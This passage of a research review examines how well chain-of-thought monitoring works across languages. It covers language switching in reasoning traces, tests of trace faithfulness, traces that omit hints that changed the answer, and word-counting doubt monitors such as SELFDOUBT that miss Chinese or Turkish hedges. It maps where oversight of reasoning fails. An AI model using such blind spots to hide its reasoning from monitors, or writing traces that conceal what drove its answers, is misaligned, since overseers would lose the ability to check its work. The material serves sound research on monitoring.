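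Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have learned these phrases from examples during fine-tuning, or it may have developed its own cues for checking its work, which did not carry over well from one language to the other. Reinforcement learning can make such a word more frequent, and Guo and colleagues report a sudden increase in "wait" during R1-Zero's training. If a model has learned that "wait" often precedes a useful check, it may write the English word whatever language it is using. The word could then become routine, which would make it a weaker sign of doubt.

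Some of these phrases mark trouble in the reasoning. In one Chinese trace, the model has to maximise a sum of two sides of a triangle and mislabels the side it knows, which gives it a wrong length for another. It switches to English as it corrects itself, writing "Wait, no, in standard notation", then relabels all three sides correctly and goes back to Chinese. But Li and colleagues put the English heading "Final Answer" in the same category, and that heading only marks the end of the work. A monitor would have to look at the phrase itself, because the category mixes hesitation with formatting.

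#### Switching when stuck

A full change of language is the kind of switch most likely to signal doubt. Li and colleagues found such changes when the model could not find a solution or recognised an error, typically on harder problems. The model often failed even after the change. In both of their examples, the doubt starts before the switch. In one trace, the model writes in Chinese that it may have misunderstood the problem or that the problem may contain an error, and only then continues in English with "perhaps". In the other, shown in the table, 也许 ("perhaps") comes before "maybe".

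An English monitor would pick up the second half of that doubt. If a model switched from English to Chinese at the same point, the monitor would lose the trace just when it became most informative. QwQ-32B-Preview rarely switched from English to Chinese on these problems. One of the few times it did was near the end of a trace about converting imaginary currencies, where it wrote 一致的结果是6 ("the consistent result is 6"), confirming its answer rather than doubting it.

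Li and colleagues suggest that a stuck model may change language to "clear its mind" or to find cues it lacks in the first language. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a test of a related idea, in which models whose reasoning seemed trapped were made to start again in English, Arabic, French or Chinese. Across two models and three sets of competition problems, the restart in another language did better than the English one in 6 of 18 comparisons and worse in the other 12. All but one of the gains were with the larger model. These switches were forced, so they may differ from those a model makes by itself, but the results give little reason to think that changing language reliably helps a stuck model.

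### Whether a switch is a sign of doubt

A language switch alone is a poor warning of a wrong answer. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77.4% of the Chinese MATH500 problems and got 9.4% of all of these problems wrong. Even if every wrong answer came with a switch, only 12% of the answers with a switch would be wrong (0.094 ÷ 0.774). That is slightly higher than the 9.4% error rate a monitor could assume without reading the trace.

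Harder problems lead to longer traces, and in Li and colleagues' data longer traces also had slightly more switches per unit of text. A high switch count may therefore be a useful sign that a problem was hard, but it doesn't show that the model was unsure of its answer, because a model can work through a hard problem at length and end up certain.

Lin and Jurgens analyzed about 80,500 responses from three models and their fine-tuned variants, adjusting for differences in model, language and question. Responses that switched languages more often were more likely to be wrong, but the effect was small. For a response with a 70% chance of being right, an increase of one standard deviation in switching frequency would lower that chance to about 67%. In their earlier set of traces from 17 models, switching frequency had no significant relationship with accuracy.

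In the larger analysis, however, responses were more often right when English was the main language of the trace, when the languages were more evenly balanced and when the foreign terms had the right meaning. A monitor that treated all mixing as a warning sign would flag many responses that are more likely to be right.

The purpose of a switch is probably more informative than its frequency. Lin and Jurgens classify the language in which a model corrects itself separately from the language of its technical terms, but their statistical analysis omits this distinction. Li and colleagues give examples of their four kinds of switch but do not report how often each occurs in wrong answers. So it is still a hypothesis that "wait" in a Chinese sentence, or a full change of language after a hedge, predicts errors better than a technical term like "Cauchy" does. Labelling switches by kind and comparing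 their error rates on problems of similar difficulty would test it.

Until then, it is best to treat a switch as a reason to read the surrounding text closely. If that text expresses doubt, the words themselves are the evidence, and no one has shown that the change of language adds much to it. If the switch only introduces a term, there may be nothing to find.

The reasons for switching also vary with the prompt's language. Lin and Jurgens compare models' habit of translating the prompt into a language they handle better to the way people switch out of their weaker language. Fine-tuning models to translate into English, without any reasoning examples, made them more likely to leave the prompt's language when they started to reason. Fine-tuning on traces that mixed languages had almost no effect on these switching habits. A switch from Yoruba to English may thus reflect a model's weakness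 in Yoruba throughout the task rather than uncertainty at that point.

### Before the switch: evidence from inside the model

A trace shows where a model switched languages but not what led to the switch. Wang and colleagues, whose entropy figures show that mixing increases with difficulty, looked for causes in the model's hidden layers using a technique called the *logit lens*. A model normally converts the output of its final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and it is likely to write one with a high score. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to estimate roughly what word the model would write if it stopped there.

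Wang and colleagues recorded only the script of the top-scoring item at each layer, such as Latin or Devanagari, the script of Hindi. When R1-Distill-Llama-70B worked on Hindi logic puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers, and Devanagari appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the traces.

They measured how closely the two moved together across difficulty levels, for Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.996, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the scripts a model prefers to work in internally.

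This reading is reasonable, but the correlation is limited evidence for it. The puzzles have only seven levels of difficulty, so each correlation is based on only a few data points, and difficulty could affect both quantities separately. Influence may also run in both directions, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and a trace that has moved into English will itself put more English into the hidden layers. Script is also a coarse measure, since "Latin" covers French as well as English, along with many variable names. The figures are averages over whole sets of puzzles, so they cannot show why a model switched at a particular word or whether it was unsure there. Wang and colleagues say they did not trace the preference back to training.

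Experiments that change a model's internal state provide stronger evidence of what causes a switch. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Some of these features respond almost only to one language. In responses where a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese, the value of the Chinese feature rose over the preceding words and was high just before the switch. When they subtracted that feature at that point, the model switched less often. Subtracting the English feature had little effect.

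So the Chinese feature helps cause the switch. But it was measured at the final layer, right before the model writes, so a high value may mean little more than that the model is about to write Chinese. The measurement does not show what raised the value. The responses studied were also ordinary ones with stray foreign words, not long reasoning traces.

Deng and colleagues also trained models to keep such features low in other languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a later report on tools for the Qwen models, found that with the larger training set, unexpected switches to Chinese fell by 72% in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters but by only 31% in one with 8 billion.

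Some switches may serve no purpose. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) added random noise to models' internal states while the models worked on English prompts. At certain noise levels, they began to alternate between English and other languages, such as Chinese. The noise was enough to cause these switches, without a harder problem or a missing word. Some of the mixed-language traces reached correct answers where single-language traces had failed, but this does not show that the models switched as a strategy.

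A developer could use a language feature to predict a switch and route the next part of the trace to a monitor that reads the new language. The feature alone would not show whether the model is about to write a technical term or is stuck.

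## How far traces in different languages reflect the model's reasoning

A monitor that understands the language of a trace can still learn little from it if the model would have given the same answer without it. Researchers test how far a trace reflects the process behind the answer (its faithfulness) by damaging the trace and checking whether the answer changes. In several of these tests, models depended on their traces more in other languages than in English. However, traces in some languages support the model's answer less often, so greater dependence on a trace does not mean that it contains a better argument.

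### Tests that damage the trace

Many of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Researchers alter a finished trace and have the model answer from the altered version. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. Otherwise, it may have recalled the answer or worked it out in its activations, without needing the written steps.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, damaged traces in four ways:

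- **Early answering** keeps only the first third of the trace.
- **Filler** replaces every character with a dot.
- **Adding a mistake** replaces one word with its opposite.
- **Paraphrasing** rewrites the first three quarters and lets the model finish the rest.

The 2023 paper used paraphrasing, which should preserve meaning, to check whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carries hidden information. But Resck and colleagues' paraphrases altered the text so much that they changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did. The researchers therefore treat paraphrasing as another way of damaging the trace.

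Their main measure is the relative fall in the probability of the original answer. If *z* is that probability after the intact trace and *z′* is the probability after the damaged one, then:

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Suppose the damage halves the probability of answer A from 0.90 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, Δlog p is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if a less confident model's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30, whereas plain subtraction would give 0.45 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. This matters because the models were less confident in languages with little training text. Δlog p also captures drops in confidence that don't change the answer. At 0.45, the model still chooses A if the other three options share the remaining 0.55 equally.

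### Recall and reasoning in eight languages

Resck and colleagues used 1,347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its professional translations. Four of the eight subjects, including world religions and clinical medicine, depend mostly on knowledge, while the other four, including formal logic and college mathematics, depend mostly on reasoning. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. None is a reasoning model, so the researchers prompted them to think step by step. The researchers also supplied the first words of each trace in the language of the question.

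The eight languages differ enormously in resource level, the amount of text available for training. CulturaX, a large collection of web text, has about 2.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of English, 31 million of Swahili and 43,000 of Yoruba. Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Bengali fall between English and Swahili.

The table shows how Δlog p changes for each tenfold increase in available text. A negative number means models depend on the trace more in languages with less text.

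| Damage to the trace | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Filler | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| One-word mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, reliance on the trace was significantly higher in lower-resource languages in every test except early answering. On reasoning questions, it did not rise significantly in any test, and it fell under early answering. For the one-word mistake, the answer's log probability on knowledge questions dropped by an average of 1.2 more in Yoruba than in English, which corresponds to dividing the answer's probability by a further 3.3.

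On knowledge questions, the mistake moved 4% of the English answers and 35% of the Yoruba ones. The answers that moved did so by about the same amount in both languages. Models thus relied on the trace for more of their answers in Yoruba, but no more heavily for each one. On reasoning questions, the mistake also moved more answers in languages with less text, but by smaller amounts, so the average stayed about the same across languages.

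Resck and colleagues count any relative fall in probability of more than about 1% as "moved", but far fewer answers changed. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed 2% of answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba. On knowledge questions with a usable answer in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

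#### The Reliance Hypothesis

Resck and colleagues' Reliance Hypothesis explains the pattern by what the model can recall. A model asked a factual question in English may recall the answer and give it despite a mistake in its trace. If it can recall less in Yoruba, it has to follow the trace, including the mistake. Calculations have to be worked out in every language, so a language's resource level should matter less for them.

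If missing knowledge makes a model less confident, and lower confidence makes it rely more on the trace, then controlling for confidence should shrink the effect of resource level. For the one-word mistake on knowledge questions, the probability of the final answer accounted for 87% of the effect, while confidence measured over the whole trace accounted for at most 5%.

This only partly supports the hypothesis. Three other measures of confidence in the final answer, including the margin between the two most likely tokens, accounted for none of the effect. The percentages are also imprecise because there are only eight languages, and confidence and resource level rise together in them. Confidence cannot explain why knowledge and reasoning questions differ, because it rose with resource level at nearly the same rate for both.

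Across the eight language averages, the correlation between confidence and reliance on the trace was −0.97, so the mistake did the most damage in the languages with the least confident answers. Among individual answers within each language, the correlation was about zero. A less confident Yoruba answer, for example, was no more likely to depend on its trace than a confident one. This is a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups vanishes or reverses within them.

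This is compatible with the Reliance Hypothesis, because how much a model knows in Yoruba is a fact about the language as a whole rather than about any one answer. An operator therefore can't use low confidence in an individual answer to tell whether the model used its trace.

#### Missing Yoruba answers

The study's main weakness is that models often failed to produce a valid response in the languages most important to it. A valid response had to contain some reasoning and an answer in the required format. The share of valid responses fell from 97% in English to 60% in Swahili and 35% in Yoruba. In Yoruba, it was 69% for Qwen, 53% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 4% for Aya. The valid responses may be unusual, and nobody knows how the models would have reacted to a mistake in the other cases.

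When Resck and colleagues left out Aya and Llama, the slope for the one-word mistake on knowledge questions shrank from −0.16 to −0.06 but stayed significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrank to −0.06 and was no longer significant. Qwen, which gave the most valid Yoruba responses, showed almost no trend on knowledge questions by the main measure.

The inserted mistakes were also inconsistent across languages. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, inserted them, and it changed just one word as instructed in 67% of English traces but only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its edits cut or rewrote the trace. The filler test doesn't need a model to edit the traces, and it gave the most robust difference between the two kinds of question.

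Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in the languages where developers test it least, which is plausible for small models and factual questions. But only 31% of the valid Yoruba answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the traces these models relied on often led to wrong answers.

### Wrong numbers in the traces of reasoning models

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, mostly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. To keep each trace in the problem's language, they began it with a sentence in that language, such as the German for "By request, I will start thinking in German".

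One test changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. The table shows how often the model then gave that wrong number as its answer.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
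| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more outside English, and less as they get larger. The table supports the claim about size mainly for English. As the distilled Qwen models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share falls from 56% to 12% in English but hardly changes in Thai and rises in Swahili. In the Llama models, the share falls in English, German and Chinese but rises in Thai and Swahili. A developer who tested only in English could conclude that large models had stopped following their traces.

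Following the last number shows only a narrow reliance on the trace, because the model may be copying the conclusion without using the steps that led to it. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the last third of the trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points in English and 22 in Thai. The wrong number lowered accuracy by 16 points in English and 67 in Thai. This means that in Thai the model could often reach the right answer without the end of the trace, even though it followed a wrong number placed there.

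Removing the first or middle third of the trace did much less harm to this model, lowering its English score by at most 4 points. Smaller models depended more on the ending. Removing the last third lowered the English score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 43 points and that of R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 59, compared with 22 for the 70B version.

A small loss of accuracy does not always mean that the model ignored its trace. On Telugu problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose by 22 points without the last third of its trace and by 36 points without the first third. These cuts corrected many answers, which suggests that the Telugu traces had been causing errors. Similarly, the 14B model's accuracy on Telugu problems rose from 28% to 87% when it received its own Chinese traces for the same problems, and its accuracy on Chinese problems fell from 88% to 40% when it received its Telugu traces.

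Qwen3-32B's results are harder to interpret. It almost never repeated the wrong number, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it had seen the problems during training. Yet removing the last third of the trace lowered its English score by 76 points. The model should still be able to give a remembered answer without that text, so memory cannot fully explain the results.

### Answers the model has before it writes them

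These results seem to conflict with Resck and colleagues' finding that a language's resource level made little difference on reasoning questions. A difference in problem difficulty may explain this. Their mathematics questions were at high-school and college level, whereas a grade-school problem may be easy enough for a larger model to solve in English without written steps. Such a problem would then behave more like a recall question.

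In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three distilled Qwen models the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of their own traces and had them answer immediately. With none of the trace, the models solved about a fifth of the grade-school problems in English, French and Chinese.

A model can also answer early because it has already written the answer down. Liu and colleagues corrected for this with a latent reasoning score, which gives credit only for right answers that have not yet appeared in the trace:

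score = average over all cut points of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

Here *a(r)* is the model's accuracy when it is given a fraction *r* of the trace, and *g(r)* is the share of those correct answers already visible in that part of the trace. If the model gets 60% of problems right from half a trace, and the answer is already visible in a third of those cases, that cut point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40.

The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The fourth column is the score divided by the average accuracy, which is roughly the share of early success that came before the answer was in the text. The last column is the score on AIME competition problems, which are much harder.

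| Language | Average accuracy on partial traces | Latent reasoning score | Score ÷ accuracy | Score on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% | 0.06 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% | 0.02 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues find that the model reaches more answers from a partial trace in English than in Swahili. They conclude that latent reasoning, which takes place in the activations and not in the text, is much stronger in languages with plenty of training text. But the gap reflects the model's weaker ability in Swahili more clearly than a greater need to write each answer out. The model also solves far fewer Swahili problems with a complete trace, and among the problems it got right from a partial trace, the answer was missing from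 the text at least as often in Swahili as in English.

Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the 32B model had solved without a reasoning trace and edited one number in each to change the right answer. In ten attempts, the model still gave the old answer at least once for 32% of the English problems, 37% of the Swahili and 47% of the Japanese. These figures are slightly too high, because about 10% of the edits left the right answer the same. When the researchers only reworded the problems, the model usually still solved them, so it was not just matching familiar sentences.

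On the AIME problems, early answers almost disappeared in every language. This is consistent with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its steps, although newer models need a trace for fewer tasks.

For a monitor looking for doubt, the timing of hesitation matters as well as the amount. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it. A "wait" after that point may be part of a routine check of an answer the model already had. Nobody has tested whether such late hesitation is less useful as a warning, or whether that differs between languages.

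### Traces that drive an answer without supporting it

A model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace is a bad argument for that answer. Suppose a model is asked which country a river begins in and writes, "The river flows north, so the answer is B." If changing "north" to "south" makes the model choose C, it was relying on the trace. But a river's direction does not establish which country it begins in, so a reader with only the trace could not tell whether B was right.

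Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces support their answers in *Beg to Differ*. They collected about 65,000 traces in six languages from six models, mostly on history, politics and general facts. They translated the traces into English, removed the final answers and asked a language model, Llama-4-Scout, which option the reasoning supported. If Llama-4-Scout chose a different option from the original model, or could not decide, they counted the trace as inconsistent with the answer.

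The table shows the lowest and highest rates of inconsistency among the six models.

| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9–3.1% | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2% | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9% | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1% | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0% | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3% | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

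Ovalle and colleagues report at least twice as much inconsistency in the four languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. This holds for five of the six models, and the ratio for the sixth, Qwen2.5-72B, is 1.9. Much of the gap comes from Korean, without which the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 2.2 across models. When the models answered correctly, only Korean differed clearly from English.

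One example of an inconsistent case is a Korean trace from Llama-3.3-70B on the question of what fraction of the world's people lived in poorer countries in 1997. The trace lists several populous countries, gives 40% or 55% as possible figures, and ends with a statement that more data is necessary. The model still chose an option, so a reader who saw only the answer would not know that the trace had left the question unsettled.

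A trace that doesn't support the model's answer is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but it is less useful in Korean than in English. Llama-3.3-70B got 21% of the Korean questions wrong, and Ovalle and colleagues' figures imply that it got 40% wrong when the trace was inconsistent with its answer. In English, the error rate rose from 11% to 43% when the trace was inconsistent. Korean traces often fail to support right answers too, which produces more false alarms.

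Some of the inconsistency may come from the method. Ovalle and colleagues had a native speaker check only the Spanish translations, and 2 of 30 contained errors. If the translation of a Korean trace dropped a step or a qualification, the judge would have counted the omission against the trace. The judge was also one of the six models under study, and its verdicts matched human judgments in only 62.5% of 24 test cases.

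These findings are compatible with Resck and colleagues' result. Resck and colleagues damaged traces to test whether the model used them, while Ovalle and colleagues tested whether a reader could reach the same answer from a trace. The two studies share only three languages (English, Spanish and Arabic) and no models, and neither measured both properties on the same traces. So it is unknown whether the traces models rely on most are also the ones that support their answers least.

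Something can also influence a model's answer through its trace without being mentioned there. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models English questions with a hint at a wrong or different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then separated the part of the hint's effect that passed through the trace from the part that bypassed it, and found that even traces that did not mention the hint carried some of its effect. A monitor searching those traces for mentions of the hint would find none, even though the text had helped to change the answer.

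Zaman and Srivastava argue that many such traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that no one should treat a trace as an explanation without further checks, though they still consider traces useful for monitoring.

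### What the model registers but does not write

Researchers can use probes to compare a trace directly with the model's activations. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave six models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Some problems were solvable, while others lacked essential information or contained contradictions. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a problem was solvable, and had a language model judge whether the model's text treated it as solvable. They then counted how often the probe and the judge agreed.

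| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.2% | 61.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 52.9% | 49.8% |

For the Gemma and Qwen models, the text matched the probe less often in English than in the other two languages. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on very little Greek, showed the opposite. The differences are small, and some disagreements are probably the probe's mistakes, because it was trained on the correct labels, not on a direct record of what the model believed.

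The wording of the prompt affected how often Gemma-4-31B's text agreed with the probe far more than the language did. When the prompt just asked for a solution to an unsolvable problem, they agreed only 27% of the time in English and 29% in Greek. When the prompt also allowed the model to say that a problem had no solution, agreement rose to 76% in English and 79% in Greek. Without that option, the model usually kept trying to solve the problem in either language, even when its activations indicated that something was wrong.

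## Monitors that count words of doubt

A program that counts words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" can find only the words on its list, and researchers have mostly built these lists from English.

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) describes a monitor that counts hedges, such as "maybe", which express doubt, and verification words, such as "check", which suggest that the model is testing its answer. The idea is that a doubt matters less if the model then checks it.

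### How SELFDOUBT scores a trace

1. **Collect candidate words.** Pandey and colleagues asked four language models, five times each, for "50 single English words" that people use when unsure, and for 50 more that people use when testing an answer. They kept the words that came up in most runs of most models, which left 41 hedges and 48 verification words.

2. **Pick the seeds.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers used one to find the ten most typical words in each group. The hedges were "possibly", "seemingly", "maybe", "apparently", "probably", "presumably", "perhaps", "likely", "reportedly" and "seems". The verification words included "check", "recheck", "verifying" and "prove".

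3. **Build a dictionary for each model.** The program takes 90 of the model's traces, without needing to know which answers were right, and collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. It then subtracts each phrase's similarity to the hedge seeds from its similarity to the verification seeds. Phrases with a clearly positive result go into the verification dictionary, those with a clearly negative one go into the hedge dictionary, and the program drops the rest. The researchers chose the cut-offs for each model by looking at the scores.

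4. **Count.** For each new trace, the program calculates the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = hedges ÷ (verification words + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero. A trace with no hedges scores 0 no matter how many checks it contains, and the program accepts its answer at once.

For all other traces, the program also uses the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage. It measures how many standard deviations the HVR and the stated confidence each lie from that model's averages, reverses the sign of the HVR result so that hedging counts against the answer, and adds the two. Suppose a model's HVR averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and its stated confidence averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trace with an HVR of 3 and a stated confidence of 90% gets −1 for hedging and +1 for confidence, for a total of 0. By default, the program accepts answers with totals of 0 or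 more and sets the rest aside.

### Results on English questions

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH, which covers many kinds of reasoning. The trace had no hedge in 25.4% of the 5,455 cases, and 96.1% of the answers in those cases were correct.

| Model | Text available | Traces without a hedge | Correct answers among them |
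|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

The Gemini figure is based on only seven cases. About three fifths of all hedge-free texts were summaries, which may have omitted hedges that the original traces contained.

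A member of the research team re-examined the 54 hedge-free answers that the tests had marked wrong, and judged that eight were clear mistakes by the model and the other 46 came from faulty grading or ambiguous questions. This would raise the accuracy to 99.4%, but nobody re-examined the answers marked right, so the audit could only raise it.

A monitor learns more from the absence of a hedge than from its presence. The models' overall accuracy was about 80.5%, which implies that answers with at least one hedge in the trace were still right about 75% of the time. Liu and Cohan found a similar asymmetry when they ranked markers by the model's confidence in answers that used them. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as a marker, and 0.27 when it didn't. This suggests that the difference between hedging and not hedging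 was fairly stable across datasets, but that differences among hedges mostly weren't.

The full SELFDOUBT score had an average AUROC of 0.79. The HVR alone and stated confidence alone each reached 0.75. Semantic entropy, which samples ten responses and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.74 with about ten times the computation. A simpler combination of trace length and stated confidence reached 0.78, and its difference from SELFDOUBT was not statistically significant across all the tests. On full traces alone, SELFDOUBT was significantly better.

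### Lists that disagree within English

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) compiled another list of doubt words in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They looked at moments when a model questioned its work although no error was apparent, and GPT-5 picked out the words that expressed the doubt. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of cases and "maybe" in 32.9%, followed by "actually", "check", "hmm", "perhaps", "might", "seems" and "alternatively". They call these nine words *epistemic tokens* and warn that the list does not cover every expression of uncertainty.

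Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that Kim and colleagues' most frequent word is missing from SELFDOUBT's published lexicon. Kim and colleagues also count "check" as a sign of doubt, while in SELFDOUBT it lowers the score. Both choices make sense, since a model that checks its work has noticed a possible problem and is also doing something about it.

*TrigReason* (2026), which describes a way for small and large reasoning models to work together, uses a third list to detect when the small model is hesitating. The list contains phrases that consistently expressed hesitation, selected by hand from 960 traces by two small models on AIME problems. Such a list fits the models and problems it was drawn from, and other models may use other words.

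Kou and colleagues studied the training of many models and found that the word "wait" mostly comes from training data. Eighteen models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, starting from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Their accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still hardly ever used the word. Of 14 models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning traces, 13 picked it up. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. A low count of "wait" can therefore reflect a model's training rather than its confidence.

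Models can also replace a missing word. When Kim and colleagues blocked their nine tokens, two models wrote "hold on" for "wait" and "it's possible that" for "maybe". SELFDOUBT sensibly handles this variety by using a separate dictionary for each model. On Claude's MMLU-Pro summaries, using only the ten seeds in each group cut the HVR's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.70. If a poorly matched English list can lower the AUROC this much, a list in the wrong language should do worse.

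### The same doubts in Chinese

With "maybe" and "perhaps" in the hedge dictionary and "check" in the verification dictionary, the trace "Maybe B. Perhaps C. Let me check." has an HVR of 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. In Chinese, the same trace could read 可能是B。也许是C。让我检查一下。 The English dictionaries contain none of its words, so its HVR is 0 ÷ (0 + 1) = 0, and the program accepts the answer as if the model had expressed no doubt.

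This is a deduction from the formula, not a result of the SELFDOUBT study. It also depends on how the program searches for words. SELFDOUBT matches only whole words by requiring a word boundary on each side, so it doesn't find "check" inside "checkers". Python's manual, as quoted in a bug report by bones7456 (2010), defines a boundary as the point between a word character and any other character. Python's *gh-69929*, a later revision of the manual, states that word characters include letters and digits from all of Unicode by default. These include Chinese characters, so there is no boundary between two adjacent Chinese characters.

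Chinese has no spaces between words. In 可能是B, the word 可能 ("possibly") comes directly before 是 ("is"), so a whole-word search misses it even if 可能 is in the dictionary.

| Trace | Dictionary | Search | Hedges | Verification words | HVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Whole words | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese | English | Whole words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | Chinese | Whole words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
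| Chinese | Chinese | Any position | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Searching at any position solves this problem but creates another. 可能 is also part of 不可能 ("impossible"), so the program would count a hedge where a trace rules out an option. To avoid this, it would need a word segmenter, which splits Chinese text into words, or at least a list of exceptions.

Whole-word searches can miss even English hedges. One of the mixed traces by QwQ-32B-Preview contains "maybe我需要找到一个多项式", with no space between "maybe" and the first Chinese character. Python's default regex mode treats the whole string as one word, so a whole-word search for "maybe" fails. The search would succeed if a space or comma followed "maybe", so the score can depend on spacing and punctuation.

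Python also has an ASCII mode, in which only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore are word characters. In this mode the program finds "maybe" before 我 in a Chinese-English trace, but it misses *quizá* ("perhaps") before a space in a Spanish one. Neither the *á* nor the space is a word character, so there is no word boundary between them.

SELFDOUBT's order of steps makes these misses more serious. The program accepts hedge-free traces before it checks the stated confidence, so a Chinese trace full of doubt would pass even if the model gave its answer a 20% chance of being right. Pandey and colleagues turn off automatic acceptance for a model if fewer than four of its 90 sample traces lack hedges, but this safeguard doesn't protect against too many traces appearing hedge-free. With an English dictionary, all 90 Chinese traces could appear hedge-free, and the program would then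 accept every answer.

### Turkish endings

Turkish puts spaces between words, so a program can easily find *belki* ("maybe"). The ending *-mIş*, which marks something the speaker inferred or heard about, is harder to count. Its vowel changes to match the verb, as in *gelmiş* ("came"), *yağmış* ("rained"), *okumuş* ("read") and *görmüş* ("saw"). A whole-word search for *miş* finds none of these. Other endings can also follow it, such as the plural in *gelmişler* ("they came").

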